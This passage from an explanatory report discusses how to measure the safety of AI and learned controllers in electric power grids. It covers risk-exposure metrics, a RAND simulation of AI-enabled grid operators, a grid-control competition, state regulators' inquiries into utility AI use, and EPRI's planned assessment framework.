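Researchers cannot test a new controller by causing faults on a public grid, so they rely heavily on simulation. Xie reviewed studies of AI safety in power systems, mostly from 2020 to 2025, and criticised them for relying on offline accuracy, a model's score on stored data. Many studies report accuracy, cost savings or how closely a controller follows its target, without calculating how the model's errors would affect voltage, frequency or reserves. They also tend to leave out changes in the grid's layout, communication delays, failed sensors and rare faults.

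The review is narrative, so it doesn't measure how common these gaps are. But the criticism matters because, if a study reported only accuracy, the security classifier would rank below the program that always answers "secure", even though the classifier is much safer.

As an alternative, Xie proposes measuring risk exposure, which multiplies the probability of each AI failure by the severity of its consequence. If a harmful coincidence deprived customers of 2,000 megawatt-hours, the security classifier's risk exposure would be about 3.5 megawatt-hours a year if faults were independent and 70 with the factor of 20. To estimate severity, researchers would feed the model's errors into a simulation of the grid. For a learned voltage controller, Xie suggests running hundreds of fault scenarios and recording how far the voltage goes beyond its limits. Another useful test would measure how quickly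 and reliably the system switches to its fallback.

Risk exposure shares a weakness with the RPN, because very different risks can have the same average. A failure that causes a loss of 1 megawatt-hour every year has the same risk exposure as one that causes a loss of 10,000 megawatt-hours once every 10,000 years. Unlike the RPN, risk exposure uses real quantities, so it makes sense to say that one risk is twice another.

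#### RAND's simulated operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, examines what might happen as more companies on a grid adopt AI. It adapts an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to consume. In each step of the simulation, one randomly chosen operator may change its decision, unless a communication failure has cut it off.

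The operators usually make good choices but sometimes make poor ones. The probability that operator i chooses action a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ Σ exp(T × u(b)), summed over all available actions b

Here u is the operator's payoff, and a higher T makes the operator more likely to choose the best action. An operator with AI can choose from all possible actions, whereas one without AI considers only actions close to its current one. The score for the whole grid is its social welfare, which is the benefit of the power consumed minus the cost of producing it, with a large penalty if production and consumption don't match.

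They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption:

- With one AI-enabled operator of each kind, the grid approached the best score, close to zero, but slowly.
- With three of each kind, it got there faster and mostly stayed there.
- With six, ten or twelve of each kind, it improved faster still, but a growing number of simulations then fell towards a much worse state.

When the researchers ran the original model, the worse state had a score of about −4.5 million, and no simulation that reached it recovered. For comparison, the average final score was about −15,000 with one AI-enabled operator of each kind and about −16,000 with three.

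Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the mistakes. An operator with a full range of actions occasionally makes a very large change that the next operator may be unable to correct. An operator with a narrow range can make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct. When the researchers restricted the AI-enabled operators to small changes too, the decline disappeared. The final score was about −970,000, which is far better than the worst state but far worse than the result with a few unrestricted operators.

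The simulation contains no learned component. "AI" here means a wider choice of actions, so an ordinary optimisation program would also count. In the original model, every operator has that wider choice, and the same decline occurred. The result is therefore evidence about large, uncoordinated changes by many operators, not about errors that a model learned from its training data.

The researchers also tested three other possible benefits of AI, one at a time: faster decisions, fewer communication failures, and a higher probability of choosing the best action. None of these caused a similar decline. The researchers could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they describe their findings as suggestive. The score measures economic welfare, not the number of overloaded lines or customers without power.

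The suggestion to put a fixed limit on how far a controller can change its output in one step still seems sensible, because it would reduce the harm from a large mistake, whatever its cause. Engineers can build such a limit without a neural network and test it by conventional means. They would need to choose it carefully, since the score of −970,000 shows that a tight limit can also prevent useful changes.

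A separate study, summarised by RAND, modelled the use of AI during one very cold week in Europe. Software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Software that moved electricity use to cheaper hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Larger reserves give operators more room for error, so a learned component can make the grid safer in that respect even as it adds new failure modes. Modelling a single week is not enough to estimate how often those failures would occur.

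#### Learned control in unseen conditions

The French transmission operator RTE and its partners tested learned control more directly in the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competition. Competitors trained software agents that could switch equipment at substations, reconnect lines and change the output of power stations. The organisers then ran the agents on simulated weeks not used in training. One track included an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and the other varied the shares of wind and solar power.

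One team's agent won both tracks but did not keep the grid running through every test week. The organisers chose difficult weeks, so the share it survived is not an estimate of the probability of a blackout on a real grid. The competition is also six years old, so its results are little evidence of how well newer agents would do. Its design is still useful because it measures whether the grid survives rather than how closely the agent's answers match stored ones.

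### What utilities use and what regulators ask

Utilities already use learned models for many tasks. According to RAND, grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict changes in supply and demand. Mondaq (2026) reports that power station owners use it to bid in electricity markets, run plants, plan maintenance and detect wildfires. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes three projects that are moving from pilot to production.

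These lists show that the technology is in use, but not how much it can do on its own. A model that "isolates faults" might open a switch itself or only suggest that a person open it. An analyst would need to know which before filling in the row for human safeguards.

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which the commission will use to decide what rules are needed. Some utilities already use AI for inspecting equipment, modelling outages and customer service. Walton (2026) describes the order as an audit covering gas, water and electric utilities in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

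Arizona's regulator started earlier but is asking for less. *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026) announces an inquiry that began on 24 March. The commission requests information on how utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and promises a workshop before the end of the year. The stated purpose is to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, so the inquiry is as much about adopting AI as about its risks.

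WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator in October to review utilities' use of AI. They want details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight. Those details would fill a gap in the worksheet by showing where a person can still stop an error.

An analyst could use an inventory to identify which functions need a worksheet. It would supply occurrence scores only if utilities also reported how often each model ran, how often it was wrong and under what conditions. They would have to include harmless errors, such as a model missing an insecure hour in which no line failed.

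Existing rules still apply to a grid that uses AI. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for power generators, and according to Mondaq, companies can face penalties even for unintentional violations. The standards also require strict control of changes to systems with access to important grid equipment, which may be hard if a vendor updates a model often. But as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations.

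#### EPRI's planned list of failure modes

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, is developing a common method for assessing these systems. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes three products: a risk framework that includes failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for evidence, and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC, PJM, several large utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

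EPRI is still preparing the failure modes and evidence templates. It plans to work on the basic structure in the first six months and on test protocols and pilot projects in the next six. It intends to publish version 1.0, with templates for safety and reliability cases, in months 13 to 18 and to release the full toolkit in 2028. For now, a utility that wants to analyse a learned component has to write its own list of failure modes.

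The plans do address some problems that a standard FMEA does not. Each important use of AI would have a file that records its purpose, data sources, limitations, test results, monitoring and incidents, and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI also wants separate evidence from the vendor of a model and the utility that uses it. The vendor can show how a forecasting model performed on past data from other regions, but only the utility knows its own customers, weather and fallback procedures.

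As with Torc's worksheet, many of the people writing the list have a stake in the result, since their companies sell or use the systems it will cover. NERC and grid operators are taking part, which may help balance those interests.

### Why grids have no equivalent of fleet mileage

Miles are a useful unit for measuring car safety because every car drives them and most crashes are recorded. No single unit works as well for grids. A forecasting model makes a prediction for each hour, a relay acts only when it detects a fault, and a controller may adjust its output every few seconds. An operator could report a million correct adjustments by a controller that had never been in a dangerous situation.

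Grids also differ from one another in their lines, power stations, weather and operating rules, whereas two of Waymo's cars can run the same software on the same street. If 50 operators each had a classifier like the one in the example, with faults 20 times more likely in the missed hours, they should expect one harmful coincidence among them about every seven months. But if they used different models on different grids, one operator's record would be weak evidence of another's risk. Using the same model would make their combined record more informative, but one systematic error could then affect all 50.

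Safeguards hide many errors. Reserves cover a poor forecast, and an hour of insecure operation passes without incident if no line fails. When an outage happens, investigators may find a fault, a wrong setting, a delayed operator response and a misleading model in the same chain of events. They then have to work out whether the outage would have happened without the model. Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same county, but they can't run a grid with and without the model on the same afternoon.

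The errors of some learned functions in power grids are easier to measure than those of a pedestrian detector. An operator can check every hourly demand forecast against meter readings within hours, which gives 8,760 results a year without paying anyone to label them. But only a few of those hours are extreme enough to threaten supply. For security assessment, engineers can run the full simulation afterwards to find every insecure hour that the classifier missed, to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

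Relays come closest to having a proper failure rate. NERC collects data on both correct operations and misoperations of protection systems, so it can calculate the share that were misoperations. A learned relay could have the same kind of record, although it would be exposed to few faults in a single year.

A log of an automatic controller's actions is not enough evidence, because the grid's later state depends on those actions. A utility can first run the controller in shadow mode, which means recording what it would have done without connecting it to any equipment. This trial can reveal a plainly dangerous command, but it can't show how the grid would have reacted or what the controller would have done next.
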